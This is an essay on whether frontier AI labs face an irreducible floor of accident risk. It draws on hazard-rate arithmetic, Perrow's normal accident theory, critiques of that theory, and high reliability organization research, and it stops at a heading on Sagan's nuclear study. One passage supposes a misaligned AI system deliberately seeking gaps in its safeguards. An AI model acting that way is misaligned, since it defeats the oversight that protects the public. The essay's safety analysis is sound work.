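# Is There an Irreducible Floor of Accident Risk at Advanced AI Labs?

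## What a floor on accident risk would mean

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the world's most capable AI systems. Many researchers, including some at these labs, think an accident with such a system could do enormous harm, and the labs employ people to make that less likely. The risk may keep shrinking as safety effort grows, or there may be an irreducible floor, a level above zero below which the risk does not fall, however much safety effort a lab makes while it goes on building advanced AI.

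Whether accident risk has a floor affects what a government or the public can reasonably ask of a lab. If there is no floor, a lab that carries too much risk needs more safety work, or more time for it. If there is a floor and it is above the level society will accept, safety work stops helping at some point, and the remaining remedy is to build less or not at all.

### Terms and units

An accident is harm that the lab did not intend. It may come from human error, a faulty system, or an AI system that acts against its developers' wishes. Deliberate misuse by outsiders is a separate problem, except where a safeguard against it failed by accident. Safety specialists also distinguish accidents from incidents, which are events that could have become accidents but did not. *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems* (Elvik and Voll, 2014) gives examples from Norwegian railways.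 A derailment is an accident, while a train stopping a few metres past a red signal is an incident. The railways recorded about 500 incidents for every accident.

A catastrophe is an accident that does very large or irreversible harm to society, but papers differ on which harms qualify. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economics paper on whether faster technological progress endangers civilization, counts only human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A probability calculated for one of these events does not apply to the other, still less to an accident that kills ten thousand people but does not end civilization.

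Risk, in the vocabulary of ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, combines the probability of harm with its severity. Fix the severity at "catastrophe" and only the probability is left to argue about. Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards. Residual risk is what remains once the safeguards are in place, and the gap between the two measures what the safeguards are worth, as a former ExxonMobil engineer points out in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research group that warns against building superintelligent AI.)

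Engineers usually state risk per year, because probabilities are hard to compare without a stated period. The hazard rate is the probability of a catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before. When there are several labs, the natural unit is the lab-year, which is one lab operating for one year. Five labs operating for 30 years make 150 lab-years.

A floor on accident risk is a particular level above zero that a lab cannot get below. According to ISO/IEC, every product includes hazards and so keeps some residual risk, and MIRI's engineer writes that nobody can eliminate risk completely. Both claims can be true even if there is no floor. If a lab cuts its yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%, then to 0.01%, and so on, the risk never reaches zero but eventually falls below any level above zero.

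### How risk could respond to effort

On the most hopeful view, residual risk falls toward zero as safety effort increases. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a model of this kind, in which each fixed addition to the stock of safety knowledge halves every later hazard, so ten additions divide it by about a thousand. The halving is an assumption, and Gan concedes that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

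A curve that levels off can look much the same at the start. If R₀ is the inherent risk, F the floor and E the units of effort, one simple version is

R = F + (R₀ − F) / 2ᴱ

If F is zero, each unit of effort again halves the risk. Now suppose the inherent risk is 1% a year and the floor is 0.1%. Two units of effort bring the risk down to about 0.33%, compared with 0.25% without a floor, a difference too small to detect in real data. After ten units, the risk is just over 0.1% with the floor and 0.001% without it, a hundredfold difference. An observer who has seen only the early, steep stretch cannot tell which curve the lab is on. A cause of accidents that extra safeguards do not reach could keep F above zero. The best-known candidate comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that certain complex systems produce unforeseen combinations of failures.

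The curve might also fall and then rise again, because each added safeguard is one more thing that can go wrong. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear safety, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards at nuclear sites can raise the risk they are meant to reduce. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan retells Sagan's example of an aircraft with spare engines. A spare helps if another engine stops, but each extra engine also adds a chance of a fire that could bring the aircraft down even if the other engines keep running.

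As an invented example, suppose that on any flight each engine has a 1 in 100 chance of stopping and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal fire, that the engines fail independently, and that one working engine is enough to land. Two engines then give about 120 crashes per million flights, three give 31, four give 40 and five give 50. The crash rate is lowest with three engines, so changing the number of engines cannot bring it below 31 per million flights.

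That minimum is a floor for only one kind of effort. A manufacturer that halves the chance of an engine fire without changing the number of engines lowers the three-engine figure to about 16. The same is true of Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a guard force in which some guards are infiltrators. As managers hire more guards, security first rises, then falls before reaching the target. But the model holds the managers' capacity to control the guards constant while the force grows, and Ghaffarzadegan concludes that this capacity has to grow as well. Yellman (2006) objected that Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy, and used service experience with airliner engines to separate failures that one engine induces in another from failures with a common outside cause. Designers can look for both kinds and work on them. Safeguards need to be chosen carefully because they can backfire,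 but these examples give little reason to think that careful choice must reach a limit.

### What "irreducible" can mean

People who call a risk irreducible may be making any of three claims, and it is easy to cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

The boldest claim is that no amount of effort can bring risk below a certain level. This would be a structural floor, set by the nature of the technology or of the organizations that run it. It is very hard to prove, because the proof has to cover redesign and safety methods that nobody has invented yet. ISO/IEC put inherently safe design, which can remove a hazard altogether, ahead of guards and protective devices, which can fail even when they are well designed. Anyone who asserts a structural floor for AI needs to explain why no redesign could remove the hazard and still leave something that counts as advanced AI.

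A practical floor is the level at which risk could still be reduced, but nobody will pay to reduce it. Regulators routinely use this idea. British inspectors have to decide whether an employer has brought risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the test explained in *ALARP "at a glance"* from the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator. What is practicable changes, so the standards bodies ISO and IEC ask standard-writers to review the tolerable level of risk when better protection becomes affordable.

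A practical floor can look just like a structural one in accident statistics. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes risk management as reducing a risk until it is acceptable. An industry that works this way will tend to show a plateau at the level its managers found acceptable, so the plateau alone does not show whether they could have reduced the risk further.

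A floor can also be a limit on knowledge, meaning that nobody can show the risk to be lower. Elvik and Voll found this problem with Norwegian trains. The accident rate fell by more than 80% from 1962 to 2011, but those fifty years included only two major accidents, which killed 27 people in 1975 and 19 in 2000. Whether a given decade includes such an accident is largely luck, so a recent decade is a poor guide to the current risk. No AI lab has a fifty-year record. A lab's true risk might be one in a million a year while the best available evidence shows only that it is below one in a hundred. A regulator who wants proof of safety would lack it whether the true risk was one in a million or just under one in a hundred, although the people exposed would face almost ten thousand times more risk in the second case.

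All three claims apply only if the lab keeps building. A lab can always avoid an accident with a dangerous system by never training it, and MIRI's engineer thinks the best prevention available is to refrain from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Stopping would not necessarily bring the world's total risk to zero, because other labs may continue. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also note that where a risky technology already exists, further development can also lower risk, for instance by hastening technical solutions.

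### How yearly risks add up

Even a tiny floor on yearly risk can matter, because the risk recurs every year. The simplest case is a constant hazard rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an analysis of how AI agents fail at long tasks, explains this case by analogy with a radioactive atom. The atom is equally likely to decay at any moment, so its chance of survival shrinks exponentially. If the yearly hazard rate is h, the chance of getting through n years without an accident is (1 − h)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows for any fixed h above zero.

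If five labs run for 30 years, each with a hazard rate of 0.1% per year, the chance of getting through all 150 lab-years without a catastrophe is 0.999^150, or 86%. That leaves a 14% chance of at least one. Gan calculates such probabilities as 1 − e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, here 0.15. The half-life is about 693 lab-years, or 139 calendar years with five labs. The calculation assumes that the labs' accidents are independent. If all five had the same weakness and always failed together, the risk over 30 years would be only 3%.

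The total is very different if the hazard rate falls. A lab that starts at 1% and halves its risk every year runs 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on, which comes to about 2% over all future time. *Survival Strategies* (2008) gives a rule for such cases: if each year's risk is a fraction b of the year before, the risk over all future years is equivalent to 1/(1 − b) years at the starting risk. Halving is therefore equivalent to two years at the starting risk. The total depends heavily on how fast the risk falls. Elvik and Voll found that most types of railway accident became 3 to 5% less likely each year, and a lab that improved by 4% a year from a start of 1% would face the equivalent of 25 years at the starting risk, or about 22% in all.

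Long-run survival is possible only if cumulative risk is finite, a general condition that Trammell and Aschenbrenner state for civilization as a whole. If the hazard rate has a floor above zero, cumulative risk grows without limit. It can also do so without a floor, if the hazard rate falls toward zero too slowly for the sum to converge. The table shows four paths for one lab's hazard rate, each starting at 1% in the first year.

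| Yearly risk | Catastrophe within 30 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 26% | 63% | certain |
| Halves each year until it reaches a floor of 0.1% | 4.4% | 10.9% | certain |
| 1% divided by the number of the year (1%, 0.5%, 0.33%, …) | 3.9% | 5.1% | certain |
| Halves each year without end | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

An outcome marked "certain" in the last column can be very far in the future, so for the next few decades the height of a floor matters more than whether one exists. Humanity already lives with some natural risk of extinction, which is below 1 in 870,000 a year according to an estimate cited by Trammell and Aschenbrenner. Few people worry about that risk, though it too would eventually make extinction certain if it never fell to zero.

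The certainty argument also depends on the hazard rate itself staying above a fixed number. It fails if the number only reflects uncertainty about the true rate, because being unable to rule out a catastrophe doesn't make one inevitable. Suppose 0.1% is the average of a 1 in 10 chance that the true rate is 1% and a 9 in 10 chance that it is zero. The chance of a catastrophe over 150 lab-years is then about 8%, and it never rises above 10% however long the labs run.

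### Risks that last and risks that end

These sums are based on the assumption that the danger continues for as long as the labs do, which may not be true. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the distinction between a state risk, which lasts as long as one stays in a given condition, and a step risk, which arises in moving from one condition to another. An asteroid strike is a state risk, so the total risk grows with every year of exposure. A step risk ends when the transition does, and its total does not generally depend on how long the transition took.

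Gan finds both lasting and transitional risks in an AI lab. Operating a model of a given capability is a lasting risk, because each month of use is another chance for the model to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, is a transitional risk. While development is paused, the transitional risk is gone but the lasting risk remains.

Suppose that reaching some final, well-understood kind of AI takes ten new generations of models, each with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe that no safety work can reduce. The total risk is about 5%, whether the labs take five years or fifty. Catastrophe is still far from certain, even though every generation has a floor on its risk, because there are only ten generations.

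The EA Forum entry describes AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk. That is plausible if development reaches an end point after which the systems stay reliably under control, in which case it would be a mistake to multiply a yearly floor over centuries. It is much less plausible if labs keep training systems that nobody understands or keep running dangerous ones. A figure such as 0.1% per lab-year for 30 years therefore combines an estimate of how safe the labs are with a forecast of how AI development will go.

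## Normal accident theory and the case for a floor

The best-known argument that some accident risk is irreducible grew out of the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Charles Perrow, who advised the presidential commission that investigated the accident, came to think that even a company that tried very hard to prevent accidents would eventually have had one there. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, he extended that conclusion to a class of technologies.

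### Perrow's argument

Perrow explains in *Accidents, Normal*, a 2001 encyclopedia article, that any part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies. So designers add backups, buffers and alarms, which handle the failures they foresaw. Occasionally, though, two or more small failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated, which gets past the safeguards and confuses the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the problem spreads before they can work out what is happening.

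The result is a normal accident, or system accident. Perrow calls these accidents normal because the possibility is built into the system, though he expects them to be rare. Component failure accidents, in which a part breaks and the consequences follow in a way people understand, are far more common, and Perrow thinks people could prevent them. In the purest kind of system accident, nobody was in a hurry or did anything seriously wrong. More care would not have helped, so accidents of this kind may set a floor on risk.

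There are too many dangerous combinations of failures for designers to list them and guard against each one. Suppose a hypothetical plant has 100 parts, each with a 1% chance of being out of order on a given day, independently of the rest. Four particular parts will all be out of order on the same day about once in 270,000 years. But the plant has 3.9 million different sets of four parts, so at least four parts are out of order together on about one day in 54. Most of those sets are harmless because their parts have nothing to do with one another, but more of them are dangerous in a more interactively complex plant.

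Three Mile Island was a combination of this kind. Perrow counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them, but together the failures produced readings that were correct and misleading. A maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown an important valve was closed. Two pressure gauges disagreed, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) uses this detail to warn that instruments can add to confusion.

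The operators then cut back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do, which made matters worse. The designers had not imagined that pockets of steam could cause misleading readings, or that zirconium in the core could react with the water. More than half of the core melted. About two hours into the accident, a newcomer to the control room saw what was wrong. Perrow thought that otherwise the whole core could have melted and released a great deal of radioactivity.

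### The grid of complexity and coupling

Perrow sorts technologies by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. Interactions are complex when parts sit close together, share connections, feed back into each other and can be observed only indirectly. A chemical plant is complex partly because it uses waste heat from one process to warm another. An assembly line is linear because a fault in the middle does not interact in unexpected ways with a fault near the end. Coupling is tight when the process cannot be delayed, the steps have a fixed order, only one method works and there is little slack in supplies or staff.

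| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research and development firms |

System accidents belong to the top right cell, the only one where complexity and tight coupling occur together and operators face a problem that they neither understand nor have time to study. When a dam fails, engineers understand what is happening even if they cannot stop it. Universities are full of unexpected interactions, but a dean can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

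The usual remedies work poorly in that cell. Extra safeguards can backfire, as the new device at Three Mile Island did, and can also lead people to take more risks. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Its rocket joints had a primary and a backup rubber seal, but the two were not independent, because the backup failed as a result of the primary failing. Confidence in the backup had helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather.

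Reorganizing the staff is difficult because tight coupling and complexity require opposite structures. Tight coupling requires central control, since events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. Complexity requires decentralized control, since only the operators closest to an odd combination of small failures can make sense of it. An organization that centralizes can respond quickly and consistently, but it is more likely to misunderstand what it is responding to. Perrow doubted that an organization could be both centralized and decentralized, and saw no clear solution except a massive and inefficient redesign. Researchers who study high reliability organizations think that some organizations do manage both.

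### Tests in refineries and in a laboratory

Very few researchers had tested the theory by 2001, when Frederick Wolf published *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries*. Wolf treated a refinery as a network of process units, the pipes that link them, and the nodes where pipes and units connect and operators control flow, pressure and temperature. From these he computed an index of complexity, representing the maximum number of states the refinery could be in. Sammarco, summarizing Wolf's results in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, reports that refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous materials, and more fires and explosions.

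In a companion paper on coupling, *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) examined 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship (p = .01) between the resources available to a refinery and how often it accidentally released hazardous substances. Wolf suggests that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the chemistry of refining.

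These results are good evidence that complexity and coupling are associated with more accidents, at least in one industry, but they are weaker evidence about whether accident risk has a floor. An index built from units, pipes and nodes also tends to rise with a refinery's size, and a bigger refinery has more equipment that can leak. Comparing refineries also doesn't show how risk changes when one refinery keeps adding safety effort. And if coupling is partly a budget decision, a refinery can loosen it by spending more, which suggests a practical floor rather than a structural one.

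Sammarco tested a different step in the argument, that complexity confuses operators. Thirty-two people operated a more complex and a less complex version of a simulated lighting control system, half of them in each order. They found the complex version less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. Five of 15 measures of the system's internal structure, such as the number of independent paths through it, were correlated with these judgments. Nobody could have an accident with the simulated system, so the experiment supports this step but doesn't test the rest of the argument.

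### Objections and replies

Critics most often complain that the theory's scope is unclear. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins, an Australian safety researcher, calls its concepts ill-defined. Sammarco points out that Wolf's index works only for refineries. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues reproduce, Perrow concedes that the positions on the grid may partly reflect a rough idea of how often each technology had system accidents. If so, the grid cannot also be evidence that complexity and coupling cause those accidents.

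Leveson and colleagues compared Perrow's grid with accident records and found a poor match. The grid puts nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most accident-prone technologies, yet in more than 60 years no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident, and airliners seldom crash. Mining is low on the grid but has always been dangerous. The mining example is unfair to Perrow, who expects mines to have many component failure accidents and few system accidents. The critics also unfairly cite accident-prone chemical plants as a case of supposedly safe manufacturing, when Perrow lists chemical plants among the complex, tightly coupled systems. The records of aircraft and nuclear weapons are harder to reconcile with the grid.

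Hopkins also objects that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents, and Perrow's own examples support this. Perrow writes that Challenger, the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl reactor explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which all happened after the book was published, were not true system accidents. He considers all four avoidable because designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that people usually knew about the hazards behind such disasters and failed to act on them. If that is right, a floor made of system accidents lies well below the accident rate of most industries, and a lab could remove a lot of risk before reaching it.

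Normal accident theory calls accidents "inevitable" but gives no rate, so it can't tell us how low the floor is. Williams and Yampolskiy retell an argument by Shrivastava and colleagues that uses the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer of safety is a slice of cheese and its weak points are moving holes. However many slices there are, the holes eventually line up and let an accident through. But that may take much longer than anyone will run the system, in which case the inevitability is "immaterial for practical purposes".

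Small failures can also become rarer. In the invented plant with 100 parts, halving each part's chance of being out of order reduces how often four or more fail together from once in 54 days to about once in 600. The argument so far sets no limit on such improvement. It shows that risk stays above zero, which is a weaker claim than a floor. To establish a floor, Perrow must also show that safety measures add about as much new danger as they remove, at least beyond some point.

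Leveson and colleagues reject that step. They agree that redundancy adds complexity and has limited value, but they rank it among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Engineers can instead replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary complexity, or separate parts so that a problem in one does not spread to the others. Designers deliberately loosened the air traffic control system, for example, by dividing it into sectors with limited handovers between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

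The same critics make the problem look worse in one respect, because they show that an accident can happen without the component failures that begin Perrow's accidents. Leveson and colleagues describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft in which every part did what its specification required. The landing legs produced a spurious signal when they unfolded, as engineers knew they would. The software registered the signal as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still descending. More reliable parts would not have prevented the loss, but a designer who considered the legs and the software together could have. The case therefore suggests that system-level design can prevent such accidents.

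Perrow and his critics disagree less about redesign than their reputations suggest. Perrow writes that almost all systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have become more linear or more loosely coupled, and that nuclear plants may do so in time. The Canadian reactor design was reportedly more forgiving than the American one but much less efficient. Leveson and colleagues agree that simple, loosely coupled designs often perform worse. The theory therefore supports a floor for a particular design. Whether an industry gets below that floor depends largely on how much performance it will give up, so the floor is a practical limit unless no simpler design can do the job at all.

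### From accidents to catastrophes

Even an unavoidable accident need not be a catastrophe. Perrow added this point to the theory because of the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where toxic gas from a Union Carbide plant killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Hundreds of plants had been able to cause such a disaster for decades, but only the one in Bhopal did. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as disastrous if the other necessary conditions had been present.

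Those conditions include a large amount of poison, wind in the wrong direction, people living nearby in buildings that let the gas in, no warning and a poor emergency response. The chemical plant at Flixborough in England exploded on a Saturday in 1974, when few workers were in the plant and most of the townspeople were out shopping. Perrow concludes that catastrophes are very hard to have for much the same reason that system accidents are rare, which is that all the necessary conditions have to occur together.

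Catastrophic risk has a floor only if both the accident rate and the chance that an accident becomes a catastrophe stay above zero. Normal accident theory is about the accident rate. The chance that an accident becomes a catastrophe can be reduced separately, and Perrow recommends several ways to do so, such as smaller operations and sites far from cities. The 17 American releases suggest that this chance can be fairly low even without much planning. If each release had carried an independent 1 in 6 chance of a disaster on the scale of Bhopal, the probability that none of the 17 caused one would have been under 5%.

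It is unclear how much of this reassurance applies to AI. Distance protects a town from a chemical plant but does little against a system that acts over the internet. The argument from luck also assumes that the conditions for a disaster come together by chance. A misaligned AI system might deliberately look for gaps in its safeguards, which could make an accident much more likely to become a catastrophe than in the chemical industry. A lab can still apply the principle behind Perrow's remedies by limiting what a system can reach and how many copies of it run.

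### Where AI falls on the grid

An AI lab is a research firm, and Perrow put research firms in the loosely coupled half of the grid. A lab can postpone an experiment or repeat a training run. If it belongs in the dangerous cell, that is because of the systems it builds and how it runs them.

In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, the legal scholar Maas (2018) placed many AI systems in that cell. They are opaque, so operators have to infer what is happening inside from the outputs. Many also act too fast for a person to step in, especially on financial markets, in cyberspace and on the battlefield. Because the systems are opaque, people may also fail to recognize near misses and so cannot learn from them. Maas expects monitors, automatic fail-safes and tripwires to add parts that can fail without anyone noticing, and doubts that designers can remove the risk without giving up many of the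 technology's benefits.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, took a more qualified view. On their version of the grid, the AI of the time was complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few developers connected one model directly to another. They expected AI to move into the dangerous cell, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled, as such connections became more common. That placement is now out of date, since developers run teams of AI agents that act on each other's output. Like Perrow's theory, their broader claim that a major accident is only a matter of time gives no accident rate. They also cite Chernobyl as the kind of disaster Perrow described, although Perrow did not count it as one.

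None of these papers measures the complexity or coupling of an AI lab, so the placements are informed judgments. They are more useful for identifying the features that put a lab at risk and asking which of those features the lab could change.

Coupling looks the easiest to change. Maas notes that an AI system is more flexible than a nuclear plant, and suggests limiting its speed and autonomy outside the settings it was built for. Using different kinds of AI system side by side would also make it less likely that they all fail together. Bianchi and colleagues suggest a confirmation screen, so that a language model in a car, for example, could not brake or steer until a person agreed. This loosens the coupling only if the person has the time and information to say no. Maas describes American Patriot missile crews who trusted an automated system and authorized attacks on friendly aircraft. A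 lab that wants people to check its agents' work has to slow the agents down enough for people to keep up, which makes the agents less valuable.

Opacity is a harder problem. The reply that engineers choose how complex their designs are works well for the software and procedures around a model, but less well for the model itself, because much of its internal structure comes from training. Simpler designs have existed, though. Bianchi and colleagues recall that machine translation once ran as a series of separate steps, with checks between them that could stop an error from spreading. A single neural network has replaced both the steps and the checks. No one has shown that a lab could build today's most capable systems in such a legible way. If it cannot be done, opacity is the theory's best candidate for a structural floor.

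Tools that explain a model's behavior could make a system less opaque without redesigning it. Williams and Yampolskiy think such tools can be useful, but warn that a wrong explanation may be worse than none, as with the misleading gauges at Three Mile Island. They describe a simulated household robot that explained its own failures correctly about 90% of the time and helped inexperienced users fix them. Operators who rely on such a tool need to know when its explanations might be wrong.

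Kroll and colleagues put less weight on the technology and more on the organizations that build it. They describe AI developers that reward releases and growth, treat good benchmark scores as proof of safety, and give safety reviewers no veto. They also object to making safety the job of separate filters and guard models, because safe components can still form an unsafe system. They set aside the dangers of hypothetical future AI, so their argument applies more directly to ordinary accidents than to a loss of control over AI. Most of the faults they list are ones managers could correct, for instance by giving reviewers a veto and agreeing beforehand which findings will stop a release. Kroll and colleagues still think safety work can reduce the risk but never "solve" it, which is compatible with a risk that keeps falling.

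Competition is the feature a lab has least power over. Maas expects a race between developers to push even those committed to safety toward releasing barely tested systems, and to discourage them from sharing incident details that might help a rival. A lab that slows down on its own may lose customers and staff to one that does not. Rules that bind every lab would change that incentive, so competition can limit how far one lab could reduce risk alone without limiting how far all labs could reduce it together.

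## High reliability organizations and how they keep accidents rare

Perrow thought that a complex, tightly coupled technology requires an organization to be centralized and decentralized at once, and he doubted that any organization could be both. In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, came to believe that a few organizations were doing this. The group's founders were Todd La Porte, a political scientist and former Marine attack pilot; Gene Rochlin, a physicist by training; and Karlene Roberts, who studied how people behave in organizations. Like Perrow, La Porte had worked for the Three Mile Island commission. The group accepted that organizations running such technologies could be expected to fail eventually, and wanted to know why some had not.

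High reliability organizations run a hazardous technology with far fewer serious accidents than would be expected from its hazards. If other organizations can copy them, managers can remove much of the risk that Perrow blamed on technology.

### Fieldwork on aircraft carriers

The group first studied the US air traffic control system, a Californian utility's electricity operations, and flight operations on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the *Enterprise* and the *Carl Vinson*. It later added the utility's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon. *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) explains that the researchers chose these cases because they already believed them to be reliable. They never meant to test a large sample to see which organizations qualified.

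Over three years, researchers went to sea for five to ten days at a time and typed up notes every few hours. One might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and a third sat in the tower, learning how the crew launched and recovered aircraft. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that questionnaires and formal interviews were little use because nobody yet knew enough to ask the right questions.

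An aircraft carrier seemed an unlikely place to find safety. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) quotes an officer who compared it to San Francisco airport with a single short runway that rocked from side to side, live bombs lying around and a crew of 20-year-olds, half of whom had never seen a plane up close. Almost the entire crew changed every 40 months.

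Serious errors were nevertheless rare. To stop a landing aircraft, sailors set four arresting-gear engines for its weight and speed. By April 1987, aircraft had landed on the *Enterprise* this way 250,000 times, which took about a million settings, and no recorded error had led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced personnel thought the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years, and Rochlin and colleagues put the rate of such errors at about one in a million.

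At that rate, a typical deployment of 30,000 to 40,000 settings would carry a 3 to 4% chance of at least one serious error. The *Enterprise*'s clean record does not show that it did better than the fleet, because a ship with an error rate of one in a million would complete a million settings without a serious error about 37% of the time.

### What the crews did differently

The Navy is formally a steep hierarchy, but the researchers found that it did not run flight operations that way. The lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to halt flights without asking anyone. Superiors might criticize the decision later, but they did not punish the sailor if it was wrong, and they often praised the sailor publicly if it was right. Roberts describes a wider pattern in which decisions move to whoever has the expertise during emergencies and busy periods, while routine decisions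 stay with the hierarchy. The group's answer to Perrow's dilemma is that the organization switches between these two structures as conditions change.

The crews also checked each other constantly. During a landing, as many as a dozen people in different parts of the ship listened to the same radio traffic for anything unusual. Separate teams in separate compartments set the four engines, so all four could be set wrong together only if the tower gave a wrong order, and the tower had its own checks. Many officers could do several jobs besides their own, and some units worked below capacity so they could take over if another unit failed.

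Before each deployment, the crew spent many weeks rehearsing, first with single aircraft and then with gradually more. Even the high turnover seemed to help, because it forced people to keep teaching and kept them from becoming complacent. When the Navy cut two weeks of rehearsal on one carrier to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the researchers thought the risks were visibly higher. This is the closest the study came to testing cause and effect, but it rests on observers' impressions of one ship.

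In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed such case studies into five principles. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich summarizes them for AI researchers in AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019):

- Preoccupation with failure: people report all mistakes, study near misses, and take a long quiet spell as a sign that they have stopped looking hard enough.
- Reluctance to simplify: the organization hires people with different kinds of training, so that someone will question the obvious explanation of an odd event.
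- Sensitivity to operations: a small group always knows the state of the whole system and checks whether its behavior makes sense.
- Commitment to resilience: teams practice improvising together, because some surprises will not be in the manual.
- Loose organizational structure: anyone can raise an alarm, and news of an anomaly travels widely instead of up one reporting line.

These principles help even though, as Perrow pointed out, designers cannot list every dangerous combination of failures. A crew that finds and fixes small failures quickly has fewer of them at any one time, so combinations become rarer without anyone having to foresee them.

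### Conditions and limits

The Berkeley group's theory covers an organization's situation as well as these practices. Roberts reproduces criteria that Rochlin listed in 1993, most of which concern that situation. Society lets the organization operate only if it is safe, and also expects it to perform well. It cannot easily trade one for the other, and outsiders notice and criticize any failure almost at once. Bourrier complains that later readers forgot this half of the theory and treated the practices as a checklist for excellence, which is not how the Berkeley group offered them.

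The practices also require substantial resources. Rochlin and colleagues argued that a safe carrier needs a minimum budget, enough time at sea and experienced petty officers who stay in the service. They described the Navy as a "can-do" organization, reluctant to admit it was not ready until it was well into dangerous territory.

Crews were cautious about new technology, too. They generally changed a procedure only after some unit had shown that the new one worked better, and radar operators still wrote on their displays with grease pencils. Over decades, though, jets replaced propeller planes and angled decks replaced straight ones, and crews learned to handle them on the job. Rochlin and colleagues called the written rules a "book of historical errors". They expected the Soviet navy to lose lives while learning to run its first large carrier, unless it was remarkably lucky.

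Roberts notes that every organization in the study took many years to become so reliable. Their reliability may therefore depend on a long series of earlier accidents that they survived and learned from. An organization whose first serious accident could be a catastrophe cannot learn that way.

The group also did not claim that good organizations have no accidents. Rochlin regretted the label "high reliability" because it implied an absolute standard, and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. The theory is therefore compatible with a floor on risk, and implies only that a well-run organization can have a far lower accident rate than people would expect from its technology.

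### How strong the evidence is

Roberts concedes that most research in the field still starts with organizations that researchers believe are, or should be, reliable. That makes it hard to tell which practices matter. If unreliable organizations train just as constantly as reliable ones, for example, training does not explain the difference in reliability.

The researchers also studied parts of organizations, and one part can be highly reliable while another is not. Flight operations on the *Enterprise* had an excellent record, but the ship ran aground on a rock off San Diego. Rochlin and colleagues suspected that combining two usually separate exercises had contributed. The grounding fits the theory, because Roberts had observed that the bridge, which worked under more formal rules, would benefit from rules like those on the flight deck.

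Air traffic control is a doubtful test of Perrow's argument, because its designers deliberately loosened its coupling. Rochlin and colleagues point out that controllers stay far from the limits of what is possible, for instance by keeping aircraft five miles apart. The system's safety record may owe as much to that spacing as to how controllers work together. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the Berkeley findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

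A better test would be what happens when other organizations adopt the practices. According to Dietterich, the US Navy adopted many of them after the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Hospitals became the largest group of adopters after a 1999 report by the US Institute of Medicine drew attention to deaths from preventable errors. They introduced measures such as voluntary error reporting. Bourrier describes enthusiasm more than measured results, and doubts that a health system can ever be a high reliability organization, since a hospital works so differently from a nuclear plant or an airline. Roberts et al. (2018) also expect highly reliable networks of health services to work very differently from the classic cases.

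Hospitals are still a good place to measure the practices' effects, because there are many hospitals and their errors are common enough to count. A convincing study would compare, over the same years, hospitals that adopted the practices with similar ones that didn't, since better treatments can also lower death rates. Even a large effect would leave some doubt about whether the practices prevent catastrophes. A hospital that uses a reporting system to halve its medication errors has many errors to learn from, but a lab trying to prevent its first catastrophe has no earlier ones to study.

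### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

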